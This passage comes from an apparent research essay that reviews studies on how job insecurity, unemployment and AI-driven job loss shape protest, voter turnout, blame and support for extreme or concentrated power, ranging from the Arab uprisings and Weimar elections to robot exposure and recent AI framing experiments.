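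The effect of fear was stronger in private firms and in service jobs such as shops and restaurants, where people often lose their jobs. It was about the same during and after the recession. The study did not find a stronger effect among graduates, though many writers expect educated people with poor prospects to be especially rebellious.

Eurofound's *Job insecurity undermines democracy* reports nearly the opposite. Workers who felt insecure, and workers without permanent contracts, were less likely to vote or demonstrate. Low pay may partly explain the disagreement. Many temporary workers are badly paid, and Girardi found that insecurity mobilizes people only if they can manage financially, so a study that compares contracts without separating out hardship could find that insecure workers protest less. That would not explain the result for workers who felt insecure, since the larger analysis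 found that they protested slightly more even in the raw percentages. Girardi's study and the analysis of job fears also share the interviews from 2016–2017, so they are not independent of each other as evidence against Eurofound's finding.

Researchers disagree even more about whether a safety net dampens protest. Fear of job loss was associated with more protest in countries that spent less on welfare, the reverse of what Grasso and Giugni's argument would predict, while Girardi found no difference. McDade argues that a safety net does reduce protest, because savings and welfare payments can both replace a lost wage and people turn to protest when they have neither. Data from Europe and the United States supported this, as a drop in income was less strongly associated with protest where people had more wealth.

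McDade's result seems to conflict with Girardi's finding that comfortable people are the ones insecurity mobilizes, but the two studies use different measures. A household can live comfortably on its monthly salary and have no savings. The people most likely to protest might then be those who are managing now but would be in trouble soon after a layoff, which describes many office workers with mortgages. Neither study tested this combination of comfortable income and no savings.

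### People already out of work

Paasonen analyzed several surveys covering about 25,000 people and found that unemployed people were no more likely than employed people to have taken part in the 2011 Arab uprisings or in other protests in Arab countries. In some cases they were less likely. The International Labour Organization, by contrast, called youth unemployment a major cause of the uprisings.

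Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives, but dissatisfaction did not make people more likely to protest. Interest in politics did, and unemployed people had relatively little of it. This is close to what Jahoda and colleagues saw in Marienthal, though the two regions had very different politics, and it weakens the idea that misery alone produces revolt.

Some earlier studies had found the same thing for Tunisia and Egypt. Another, which used a first round of surveys from the region, found that unemployed people were less likely to protest, but it had counted pensioners, students and housewives as unemployed. Paasonen tried to define unemployment more carefully, which is difficult in countries where benefits are scarce and many people can't afford to have no work at all. Mohamed Bouazizi, whose suicide set off the uprising in Tunisia, sold fruit and was protesting against corrupt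 police.

Job prospects may still have contributed to the uprisings through people who had work. *Eruptions of Popular Anger*, a World Bank study, attributes the uprisings to shrinking middle-class incomes, a shortage of formal jobs, corruption and a declining quality of life. Frustration was greatest among young, educated, middle-class people in cities. Their governments had long provided public jobs and cheap services in return for political quiet, but could no longer do so. These people's position was getting worse relative to what they had expected, which fits the argument by Kurer and colleagues much better than it fits an explanation based on the unemployed poor. Unemployment was not rising, and the average rate across Arab countries in 2010 was the lowest since 1991.

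Unemployed people do sometimes protest. Baglioni, Baumgarten and colleagues describe how unemployed people in France, Germany and Italy organized themselves from the late 1990s and acted on their own behalf for a significant period. *The Unemployed and the Restless* (2026), an article in *Political Research Quarterly*, therefore starts from the conditions under which unemployed people protest. The protests of the past thirty years, including those of the Great Recession, have made it hard to treat as a general rule the older view that joblessness keeps people at home by causing depression and self-blame.

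### What a single interview can't show

Most of these results come from cross-sectional surveys, which interview each person once. If such a survey finds that insecure workers protest more, insecurity may have led them to protest. But people who care a lot about politics may also choose insecure work, for example at a campaign group or a small theater. An employer may also have refused to renew someone's contract because of a protest. Holding education and political interest constant rules out some of these other explanations, but not all.

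These surveys also have the same timing problem as Beyerlein and Hipp's data, because interviewers ask about demonstrations in the past 12 months but about current income.

The surveys also don't record what the demonstration was about. A waiter who fears for his job and attends a climate march counts the same as one who pickets his employer. This is a serious gap for the question of concentrated power, because people can protest often without ever challenging those who hold power.

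A better study would interview workers in many firms, wait until some announced mass layoffs, and then interview the same people every six months for several years. Researchers could compare those who lost their jobs with similar workers whose firms had made no cuts, to see whether protest rose at first and when it fell again. AI layoffs might make such a study easier, because exposure scores give researchers some idea beforehand of which occupations to follow.

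### Four hundred auditors

Two hypothetical groups illustrate what the evidence would predict if it also applied to job loss from AI. In the first, an accounting firm in a large European city dismisses 400 auditors on the same day, after AI systems take over most of their work. Their average age is about 40, and they have earned good salaries. Most have a mortgage, and most have enough savings to live on for about a year.

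The position of the 400 dismissed workers has worsened sharply, but they are not yet at a lasting disadvantage, and Kurer and colleagues associate this combination with political activity. They can still pay their bills, so Girardi's results suggest that insecurity would affect them more than it would affect poorer people. They all know who dismissed them and when, and della Porta's findings suggest that their protests would be fairly well organized.

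Campante and Chor cite a stronger prediction by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who thought that unemployment became more destabilizing as the unemployed became more educated. Huntington was writing about modernizing countries that produced graduates faster than jobs. Like those graduates, the auditors have qualifications that no longer lead to work. But the analysis of job fears found no extra effect among graduates, so the auditors may protest more than other dismissed workers only because educated people protest more in general.

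Girardi's estimates suggest the response might be small. Suppose the layoffs raised each auditor's risk from 0.1 to 0.5, and that 10 percent of them would have demonstrated anyway. For people living comfortably, the odds of demonstrating would rise by a factor of about 1.55, giving a chance of just under 15 percent, so 59 auditors would march instead of 40. This calculation treats differences between people as if they were the effects of an event, and a mass layoff is probably more provoking than a gradual difference in risk. Even so, these surveys have not found an effect large enough to bring all 400 into the streets.

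If McDade is right, the number would be even smaller at first, because savings cushion the loss, and the danger to the firm would come the following spring, when the savings run out. By then, however, some of the auditors will have found other work, others will have moved away, and those who remain may be too short of money for insecurity to mobilize them. They could be both angry enough and solvent enough to act for only a short time, and if Hooghe is right that sudden grievances fade, waiting would not help them.

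### Ten years without work

The second group lives in a town where a call center employed 400 people until an automated system replaced them ten years ago. Few found steady jobs afterward. The group lives on benefits, and most of its members find it difficult or very difficult to manage. In Kurer and colleagues' terms, their disadvantage is large but no longer worsening.

The evidence suggests that people who lose their jobs would protest little. The University of Cincinnati's *Mobilizing Against Unemployment* (2006) found that in six European countries between 1995 and 2002, unemployed people accounted for less than 1 percent of all public statements, decisions and protests about unemployment, and no more than 3 percent in any one country. Governments, unions and others accounted for the rest.

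Interviews with German groups that represent unemployed people help explain why. In the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Unemployed People Have a Weak Lobby* (2026), Fabian Beckmann and Florian Spohr found that these groups have very little money, and that public funding often requires them to spend their time on legal advice. Members come and go, and those who stay are getting older. Public contempt for unemployed people leads many to withdraw instead of banding together. According to Paasonen, most unemployed people also want to stop being unemployed, so they have little wish to build an identity around it.

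A new loss could still change the prediction. Kurer and colleagues point out that people can become worse off at any level of income, so if the government cut the former call center workers' benefits by a fifth, they would have a new grievance even after ten quiet years. But they have so little to spare that the same cut might also leave them unable to pay the bus fare to a protest.

The other is a movement nearby. If protests filled the nearest city every weekend, the findings of Kurer and colleagues suggest that the former call center workers would be about as politically active as everyone else, if only by signing petitions. The 400 auditors could start such a movement if their protests lasted long enough. But people who lost their jobs this spring might not want to march with people who lost theirs ten years ago, especially if the public looks down on that group. The two groups might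 also disagree about what to demand.

An 18-year-old in the town was eight when the call center closed, so she has never had a job or a better income to lose. She can compare herself with people her age in the city, but research by Kurer and colleagues suggests that being worse off than others, without a decline of her own, is more likely to discourage her than to move her to protest. If AI kept a whole generation out of work from the start, many of its members would be in her position, and it might be mainly their parents who felt the anger that follows a sudden loss.

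## Blame, and the belief that action can work

Ruth could explain losing her job at the insurance company in several ways. She could blame herself for not learning the claims software before it replaced her. She could blame the manager who bought it, the firm that built it, or a government that did nothing to slow it down. Or she could decide that technology moves on and nobody is at fault. She owes the same rent whichever explanation she accepts, but she has someone to protest against only if she blames the manager, the firm, or the government.

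### What turns a loss into anger

Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2018), in *Beyond Opportunity Costs*, draw on psychological research to explain when a setback makes people angry. People can become angry when something keeps them from a reward, and their anger grows if they believe that the setback is unfair, that someone caused it deliberately, and that they can do something about it. Anger tends to push people into action, whereas the sadness, shame and guilt that are common among unemployed people tend to make them withdraw. Aytaç and colleagues cite Arceneaux (2003), who found that people in economic trouble were more likely to vote if they blamed the government for it, and less likely if they did not.

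People can blame themselves for losing a job even when their politics should protect them from self-blame. Jacobin's *I Am Not to Blame for Unemployment Hell, and Neither Are You* (2026) warns that readers of Marxist books may do so, though employers had laid off 1.2 million workers the year before.

Job loss from AI may make it unusually hard to find someone to blame, especially for graduates whose applications get no reply. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, competition drives the outcome and nobody plans it.

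It also matters whether laid-off workers blame someone they can pressure. An accounting firm that dismisses 400 auditors has local clients who may dislike the publicity. The developer of the software that replaced them may be on another continent and have no customers in the city, so a march there would do it little harm.

### Political efficacy

Political efficacy is the belief that one can understand politics and that taking part can change something. *Health and political efficacy in context* (Shore, Rapp and Stockemer, 2019) distinguishes internal efficacy, which is people's sense of their own ability to take part, from external efficacy, which is their belief that policymakers respond. A retired lawyer who could draft a strong objection to a new law, but is sure that ministers ignore objections, has high internal efficacy and almost no external efficacy.

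In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of revolt, automation makes workers willing to join at a lower chance of success, but a worker who thinks the chance is zero still stays home. The Nation's *Why Aren't the Jobless Flocking to Zuccotti Park?*, written during the Occupy Wall Street protests, describes unemployed Americans who joined job-search groups but saw no way to get work by protesting. The labor economist Edward Wolff attributed much of this passivity to the weakness of unions since the failed air traffic controllers' strike of the early 1980s.

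Unemployed people seem to have less political confidence. Marx and Nguyen compared this confidence, called internal efficacy, across countries in 2016 and found that the unemployed tended to withdraw from politics. Schaub found a similar loss of confidence among poor Germans when their money ran short.

But people who lose their jobs may have been less involved in politics to begin with. DIW Berlin's *Poverty, Unemployment, and Political Action* (2013) summarizes evidence from a survey that has followed the same German households for decades. Political participation did not fall when people lost a job or income. It was already low, partly because of their family backgrounds. If the same holds for job loss from AI, a displaced engineer who used to attend council meetings might well keep attending. But few people like that lost their jobs in past recessions, and someone can keep up political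 habits while losing faith in them.

The shame of unemployment may outlast the unemployment itself. The University of Oxford's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study* describes research by Leo Azzollini, who found that people who had been unemployed in the past were less likely to vote, particularly if they had felt stigmatized. Part of the difference could be that these people were already less involved before they lost work, but that less obviously explains the role of stigma.

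### When unemployed people return to the polls

Aytaç and colleagues analyzed 20 American national elections between 1974 and 2014, using a government survey with about 112,000 interviews per election. Losing a job reduced turnout in nearly all of them, and by about the same amount whether unemployment was high or low. However, whether people started voting again as they remained out of work varied with the unemployment rate.

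| Election | Effect of losing a job on the chance of voting | Change from 1–4 weeks to 11–14 weeks without work |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 (highest unemployment rate of the 20) | −7.6 points | +3.8 points |
| 2000 (lowest) | −7.0 points | +1.1 points (could be chance) |

An older explanation, from the political scientist Steven Rosenstone, was that people who have just lost a job are too busy with benefit claims and job applications to think about politics, but have more time later. Aytaç and colleagues point out that losing a job also frees time, and that Americans without jobs spend more time than others watching television, looking after family and sleeping. A busy first month would not explain why the recovery in voting depends on the national unemployment rate.

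Their own explanation is that politicians change whom unemployed people blame. When many people are out of work, candidates challenging the party in power talk about it often and blame the government. In 1992, with unemployment around 7.5 percent, Bill Clinton used the word "jobs" thirteen times in his nomination acceptance speech. Four years later, with unemployment well under 6 percent, his challenger Bob Dole used it twice in his. The longer people are out of work during a campaign, the more of these messages they hear.

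With three exceptions, voting recovered in elections held when unemployment was above 5.7 percent and did not recover when it was lower. *Supporting Information for Beyond Opportunity Costs* lists 2008 and 2012 among the exceptions, because unemployment was high but voting did not recover. These two elections are hard for the theory to explain, since the financial crisis gave challengers a strong reason to blame the government.

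Aytaç and colleagues also tested the explanation on 750 unemployed Americans a few weeks before the 2016 election. One group read nothing, and a second read a news story about an unemployed woman struggling to find work. A third read the same story and a passage blaming politicians for unemployment. The story alone made people feel less guilty but did not make them more likely to say they would vote. Adding the passage made people angrier and raised their intention to vote by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Among people who had not voted in 2012, the increase was about half a point.

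The experiment's result for the second group suggests that displaced workers would not become more politically active just by finding one another online, though a forum where former translators compare job rejections may relieve their guilt.

### Who votes when unemployment is high

Burden and Wichowsky (2014), in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, found that higher unemployment in an American county led more people to vote, and that closer elections did not explain the increase. Unemployed people could still vote at lower rates than employed people, because most of the extra voters could be people with jobs. Suppose unemployment rises from 5 to 10 percent in a county with 1,000 workers. If 60 percent of employed people and 50 percent of unemployed people voted before the rise, there were 595 voters. If worry about the economy then raises each rate by three points, there are 620 voters,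 although the rate for unemployed people is still ten points lower.

Burden gave a similar explanation in 2020, in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Trump Has a Gut Feeling About What Covid-19 Means for 2020*. He wrote that unemployment raises turnout once people see it as "a communal concern rather than an individual predicament".

Washington Monthly's *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote* (2012) describes a comparison of Americans who lost their jobs in the four weeks before Election Day with those who lost them in the four weeks after. This avoids comparing different kinds of people, since both groups lost a job. Job loss before the vote reduced turnout in states with low unemployment and increased it in states with high unemployment. The increase is disputed, since Aytaç and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no study showing unemployed people more likely to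 vote than employed people.

Such patterns may have causes other than blame. Charles and Stephens (2011), in *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout*, found that rising wages and employment lowered turnout in elections for governor but not for president. They argue that people who work more have less free time to learn about politics, and that this matters most in elections that get little coverage.

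American unemployment is now well below 5.7 percent, the level above which unemployed people have usually returned to the polls. If that pattern holds, someone who loses a job to AI now would probably not vote, because few people around them share the problem and candidates have less to gain from talking about it. A candidate could still blame AI companies for job losses while overall unemployment is low, but past elections don't show how well that would work.

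### Telling people that AI replaces workers

Two recent sets of experiments tested how descriptions of AI's effect on jobs change people's political attitudes.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for political views and other characteristics. The survey was conducted in April and May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*). Respondents were also less pessimistic than headlines about the study suggest. Their average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only slightly on the pessimistic side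 of the midpoint, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*.

Dissatisfied people may simply expect the worst of AI, so Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read either that AI would replace workers or that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

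These experiments compared the two descriptions with each other, so the gap between the groups could be due to the gloomy text discouraging people, the hopeful text encouraging them, or both. Showing that talk of job loss demobilizes people would require a third group that read nothing.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read nothing, and the others read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one mentioned both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Participants then said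 whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions matching the statements.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (could be chance) |

All figures are differences from the group that read nothing. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced mobilization, although Battiston and colleagues write in their abstract that politicizing AI reduces it. The pessimistic statement made people much more likely to want intervention but barely changed their willingness to sign. The drop was mainly in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign by about 5 points. The smaller drops in Germany and Italy could be due to chance. Among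 people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by almost 7 points.

The two studies seem to disagree. Granulo and colleagues found that people who read about job losses were less willing to take part in debates about technology policy than people who read about job gains. In Battiston and colleagues' study, the pessimistic group was about 4 points more willing to sign a petition than the optimistic group. This may be because the pessimistic politician named a remedy and promised to carry it out, so readers learned of a problem and of something politicians could do about it. But the studies also measured different things. Agreeing to sign a petition takes less commitment than joining a debate, and optimists may have seen little need for a petition.

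### From concern to a signature

Among the people who read no statement, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 percent said they would sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign one but only about 3 percent did, so roughly one in fourteen of them followed through.

The gap partly reflects how the survey worked. The polling company would not allow a link to the petition next to the question, so people had to finish a long questionnaire and then go to Change.org, where signing is public. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the American population would produce a very large petition, with 6.8 million signatures. But everyone in the survey was personally invited to sign, while most people never hear of most petitions.

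Concern has probably not faded since. Battiston and colleagues cite a November 2025 Pew Research Center report showing that Republicans and Democrats were by then equally concerned about AI in daily life. That could make it easier to build a broad movement, but it also means neither party gains much by making AI its own issue.

Some people quietly became more engaged. When Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, a quarter had looked up a political leader's position on AI or automation. About half said they had become politically active on the subject or planned to, mostly by discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. These conversations can prepare people for later action, but they do not put pressure on a government or a firm.

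One reason for the gap between concern and action may be that few politicians had given people something to blame. Battiston and colleagues found that party leaders in the three countries rarely mentioned AI or automation on Facebook between 2020 and late 2025, and that party programs gave the subject little space. They think politicians hesitate because nobody yet knows who will gain and who will lose. They also cite research in which promises to protect workers won fewer votes when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring or immigration. Voters find it easier to blame lost jobs on a foreign factory than on a machine.

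The public also disagrees about what AI is doing. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 percent of respondents thought AI had a range of harmful economic effects, and 33.5 percent thought it complemented workers' skills and benefited firms and consumers. Another 12 percent were skeptical that it would have much effect, and 17 percent were very uncertain. These groups prefer different policies. A politician who blamed AI companies for unemployment would therefore have to persuade many listeners that AI had caused economic harm.

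### What a short text can show

These experiments randomly assign what people read, so a difference in how the groups respond can be attributed to the text. The surveys of precarious workers could not establish that insecurity caused protest.

These effects may not last, however. Battiston and colleagues found no remaining differences in policy preferences two months after people read the statements, though an American presidential election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between. A displaced worker would hear the same message repeatedly, in the news, at the job center and from relatives, so the effect of reading a few paragraphs may understate the effect of years of such messages.

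Reading a text also cannot take away someone's income or former colleagues. Aytaç and colleagues gave their text blaming politicians to 810 people with jobs as well, and it made them no angrier and no more likely to say they would vote, though it had done both among people who were out of work. This is a serious problem for predicting how displaced workers would react from experiments on the general public, most of whom have not lost a job to AI. A text that leaves secure workers unmoved might enrage someone who has just lost a job, and a hopeful text might insult them.

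The texts about AI are better evidence of how public debate affects people whose jobs are still safe. Those people matter too, because most of the potential signers, voters and marchers in any campaign about AI are still employed. Burden and Wichowsky's results also suggest that worried people with jobs may account for much of the rise in turnout when unemployment climbs.

### Describing job loss as inevitable

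Some forecasts present mass unemployment as something that will just happen, like bad weather. This framing could discourage people from acting, because it suggests that nobody is to blame and nothing can be done.

None of these experiments varied whether job loss seemed avoidable. The closest one varied how soon it would happen, but distant job losses can be just as unavoidable as near ones. In that March 2024 survey experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that AI would soon threaten jobs were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that the threat was far off, and they did not demand new policies.

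Research on warnings about immigration policy gives more direct support. Cruz Nichols, who studied how these warnings affect Latinos in the United States, argues that messages about threats can immobilize people by making them feel less equipped to respond. Campaigns may do better to combine the threat with a policy that people can work toward. This matches the contrast between the pessimistic politician's warning, which came with a promise, and the bare prediction that AI replaces workers.

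Granulo and colleagues similarly suggest telling people that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on work, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Their experiments show that beliefs about AI and jobs can change, but did not test this message or study why the gloomy text had its effect.

An experiment could separate the effect of blame from the effect of believing that action can work. All participants would read that AI will replace a third of the claims examiners in their state. Half would also read that insurers decided this to raise profits, and the other half that it follows from the progress of technology. Within each half, some would read that the legislature will vote on a limit in March, and others that no law could stop it. If blame drives action, the people who read about profits would be more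 active, whatever they read about the vote. If the belief that action can work drives it, the people who read about the vote would be more active.

People can believe that AI will inevitably replace workers without becoming passive. A claims examiner can accept that software will do her job and still insist on a share of the savings, because whether a society uses the software and how it divides the savings are separate decisions. Fatalism about the technology would do the most political damage if people became fatalistic about all its consequences too.

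Encouraging people to believe in their influence also has a limit, because a sense of efficacy does not by itself create leverage, which depends on who relies on whom. If AI does remove people's leverage, those who feel powerless are right, and a campaign that raised their confidence would lead them into actions that cannot succeed. People can also feel powerless when they still have leverage. Tomas, the only crane operator on the night shift, can still stop the port. If he believes that automation will come whatever he does, he may never use that power, and he will lose it once the port automates his crane.

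## Whether insecure citizens oppose or support concentrated power

Suppose Ruth, after a year without work, is angry enough to go to a rally, and her city has two on the same Saturday. Speakers at the first want a law that lets courts examine how insurers' claims software makes decisions. At the second, the governor promises to take over the insurers and their AI systems by emergency decree, pay every dismissed worker a pension, and ignore any judge who objects.

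A survey would record that Ruth had demonstrated in the past 12 months whichever rally she attended. Going to either is mobilization, which means taking a more active part in politics. Only going to the rally for the new law is clearly resistance, which means trying to stop power from becoming concentrated. The governor's plan would take power from the insurers but give it to someone judges could no longer check. Ruth might still prefer that plan, because a pension would help her more than a court case.

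Insecure workers protest slightly more than secure ones, but that doesn't show whether they would support or oppose concentrated power. The best evidence on that comes from elections.

### The Weimar elections

Germany's elections in the early 1930s are hard to reconcile with the view that hardship turns people against concentrated power. Economic output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932. The Nazi Party won the votes of less than 3 percent of eligible voters in December 1924, about 15 percent in 1930 and 31 percent in July 1932.

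*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) infers how different groups voted from census figures and district results, because the ballot was secret and there were no opinion polls. These totals limit the possible answers. If a district has 1,000 adults, 500 of them self-employed, and 600 people vote for the Nazis, then at least 100 of the self-employed must have voted for them, even if everyone else did. A statistical model then uses the differences between districts to estimate where within these limits the true number lies.

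Most social groups swung toward the Nazis by roughly the same amount, as groups do in most elections. The two groups that the depression hurt most were exceptions, and they moved in different directions.

Unemployed Germans were less likely to support the Nazis than the country as a whole. Those who turned against the government mostly voted for the Communists, though in Protestant areas many chose the Social Democrats. The strongest swing to the Nazis came from a group King and colleagues call the working poor, which included shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers, domestic employees and relatives who helped in family businesses. The depression cut their incomes, often severely, but they faced little risk of unemployment.

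King and colleagues attribute the split to what each party offered. Unemployment insurance and the Communists' promises were aimed at people without jobs. A shopkeeper gained nothing from the insurance and could lose the shop under a Communist program of common ownership. The Nazis defended private property, denounced big business and promised to revive the economy.

The Communists also wanted to replace parliamentary democracy, so unemployed people who voted for them opposed one dictatorship without necessarily defending the republic.

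As a check, King and colleagues estimated how people voted in July 1932 based on the choice they had made in 1930. The ranges cover areas with low, medium and high unemployment.

| Choice in 1930 | Voted Nazi in July 1932, Protestant areas | Voted Nazi in July 1932, Catholic areas |
|---|---|---|
| Nazis | 95–98% | 72–97% |
| Communists | 1–2% | 4–6% |
| Social Democrats or Catholic parties | 4–16% | 1–4% |
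| Other far right | 15–34% | 34–62% |
| Liberals | 13–26% | 37–84% |
| Did not vote, or chose a small party | 49–51% | 15–20% |

The bottom row is the clearest example of mobilization without resistance. In Protestant areas, about half of the people who had not voted or had voted for a small party in 1930 voted for the Nazis in 1932. Researchers who measured only turnout would have seen hardship drawing people into politics, but not which party those people supported.

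Far fewer of these people supported the Nazis in Catholic areas. The Catholic Church urged voters not to support the Nazis, and the Catholic parties had links to local welfare programs and a dense network of associations. Domestic workers supported the Nazis less than the national average in Catholic areas with low or medium unemployment, but never in Protestant areas. Catholic farm families also had their own reasons to dislike the Nazis' plans for inheritance and resettlement, so the Church's organizations may not explain all of the difference.

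The direction of these estimates is more reliable than their size. King and colleagues estimated a table of 30 entries for each district from 11 known totals. Their model implies that more than 90 percent of self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932, which seems improbably uniform. It also implies that self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the main Catholic party, a result King and colleagues cannot explain.

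Other researchers have linked unemployment to Nazi success. *Climate of Hate*, a study of the far right in Germany, reviews work that found unemployed people inclined to vote for extreme parties, both Nazi and Communist, and later work that found the pattern in 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930. Some of the disagreement could come from using local election results to infer how individuals voted. A town where a third of the workers had lost their jobs might vote heavily for the Nazis because shopkeepers who had lost customers supported them.

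Like the German shopkeepers, a freelance translator whose fees fall because clients use AI faces economic hardship without the threat of a layoff. She has no employer to strike against and may not qualify for unemployment benefits, so a party that campaigned only for laid-off workers would offer her little. She and Ruth could blame the same technology yet vote for opposing parties. The comparison with the shopkeepers has limits, because Weimar Germany was a new democracy with weak party loyalties and had been through ruinous inflation a few years earlier.

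### Financial crises and robots

Germany was an extreme case of a common pattern. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent on average, so a party with 10 percent would rise to 13. Street protests also became more common. Ordinary recessions had no similar effect, possibly because voters see a banking crisis as the result of favoritism and bad policy. If so, the effect of losing jobs to AI would depend on whether voters blamed the losses on similar failures or saw them as an ordinary downturn.

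Industrial robots are a closer parallel to AI. Studying their effect on votes is difficult because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now drive a van, and a researcher who looked at his present job would count him as unaffected. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, avoided this problem in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each person's exposure in three steps:

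1. They estimated which occupations someone with that person's characteristics would probably have had before robots arrived.
2. They scored how easily machines could do the work in those occupations.
3. They combined the result with the pace at which the person's country was installing robots that year.

People with higher exposure tended to support the radical right more, even after Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing social status, traditional values and exposure to globalization.

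An earlier working paper by Anelli and the same co-authors suggests a partial explanation. Exposure to robots made people feel worse about their finances and less satisfied with the government and with democracy. It also weakened their belief that they could influence politics. People who doubt that they can change anything themselves may withdraw from politics, but they may also find it easier to vote for a leader who promises to do it for them.

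In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared local labor markets in the United States and found significantly more support for Donald Trump in 2016 where industry had adopted more robots. They tested this against other explanations, including trade and offshoring. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

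Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so anything that moved a small share of votes could have changed the result. Robots may have changed it even if they explain only a small part of why people voted as they did.

In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, the researchers who studied Europe more modestly describe automation as one of several processes behind a political change. Stanig suspects that the reaction took a right-wing form partly because unions had declined, and the team was collecting data on union membership to test this. According to Bocconi University, where the researchers work, the effects of automation are also hard to separate from those of trade, because people who lost out from either tended to vote in similar ways.

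People vote for Trump or for radical-right parties for many reasons, including immigration, so such a vote does not by itself show support for concentrated power. A new party in opposition can also act as a check on the government. The studies of robots measure which party people chose. To show whether those votes weakened checks on the government, they would also need to measure what each party did to courts, elections and the press.

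Few campaigns in these years attacked robots or the firms that bought them, and the machines' owners faced little political opposition from the workers who were replaced. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* argues that populist parties instead blamed trade, offshoring and migration for job losses that technology had caused.

### What people think AI does to the economy

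Politicians might find it harder to redirect anger about AI because so many people already have an opinion about AI. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* is based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, then predicted how adopting such tools would affect a company's profits, prices, product quality, wages and hiring. A statistical method then grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers.

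The two largest groups were the pessimists and the optimists. The pessimists, 37.5 percent of the sample, expected AI to benefit companies and harm nearly everyone else, while the optimists thought it would make workers better at their jobs. Participants could choose up to three policies from a list of ten. Both groups often chose regulating AI, but the pessimists were more likely to choose it, along with taxing AI and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. The optimists favored education and retraining and, surprisingly, restrictions on trade.

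The belief that AI takes jobs makes people more receptive both to taxing and regulating AI, which could limit the power of its owners, and to reducing immigration, which would not. A party could therefore win these people's support by campaigning against immigration while leaving AI companies alone, much as earlier parties did when robots threatened jobs.

In the United States, pessimists were more likely than optimists to have voted for Trump in 2020. In Canada, they were more likely to have voted in 2021 for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. Their beliefs about AI cannot simply have caused these votes, because both elections took place before ChatGPT existed. More likely, party loyalties shaped what people believed about AI, or both came from the same circumstances. Still, the same fear was common among supporters of parties with very different programs.

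Workers exposed to AI do not necessarily fear it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, found that workers in more exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The pattern for exposure to robots was almost the opposite. The proposed explanation is that many workers exposed to AI expect it to make them more productive and better paid, so they see no reason to ask for protection.

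That result applies to people who still have their jobs and hope to gain. If AI later displaces them, they would lose the expectation of gain that explains their moderate politics. Relative deprivation is often strongest among people who expected to do well.

### Does using AI move people to the left?

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested how working with AI affects political views. In July 2023, 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom did three office tasks: rewriting an angry email, judging two essays arguing for and against a universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult text. A random half used ChatGPT for the tasks.

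| View afterward | Without ChatGPT | Change with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is likely to take my job within five years | 19% | −3 points (could be chance) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +9 points |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8 points |
| AI is a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10 points |
| Government should provide training (1 to 5) | 4.1 | +0.2 |
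| Own politics, from left (0) to right (10) | 4.6 | −0.3 |

Support for unemployment benefits and a job guarantee also rose slightly, though the changes were only marginally significant. Haslberger and colleagues had expected people to ask for more government help because they feared for their own jobs. Since the ChatGPT users were no more afraid of losing their jobs, the researchers concluded that people were thinking of others who might lose out.

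The move to the left has at least two other possible explanations. Participants placed themselves on the scale just after answering questions about social policy, and Haslberger and colleagues suggest that some may have adjusted their position to match those answers. Half the participants also had ChatGPT's help in judging the essays about a basic income, and what it wrote may have affected their opinions about welfare. The published version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), emphasizes support for policies such as training, and its abstract does not mention a move to the left.

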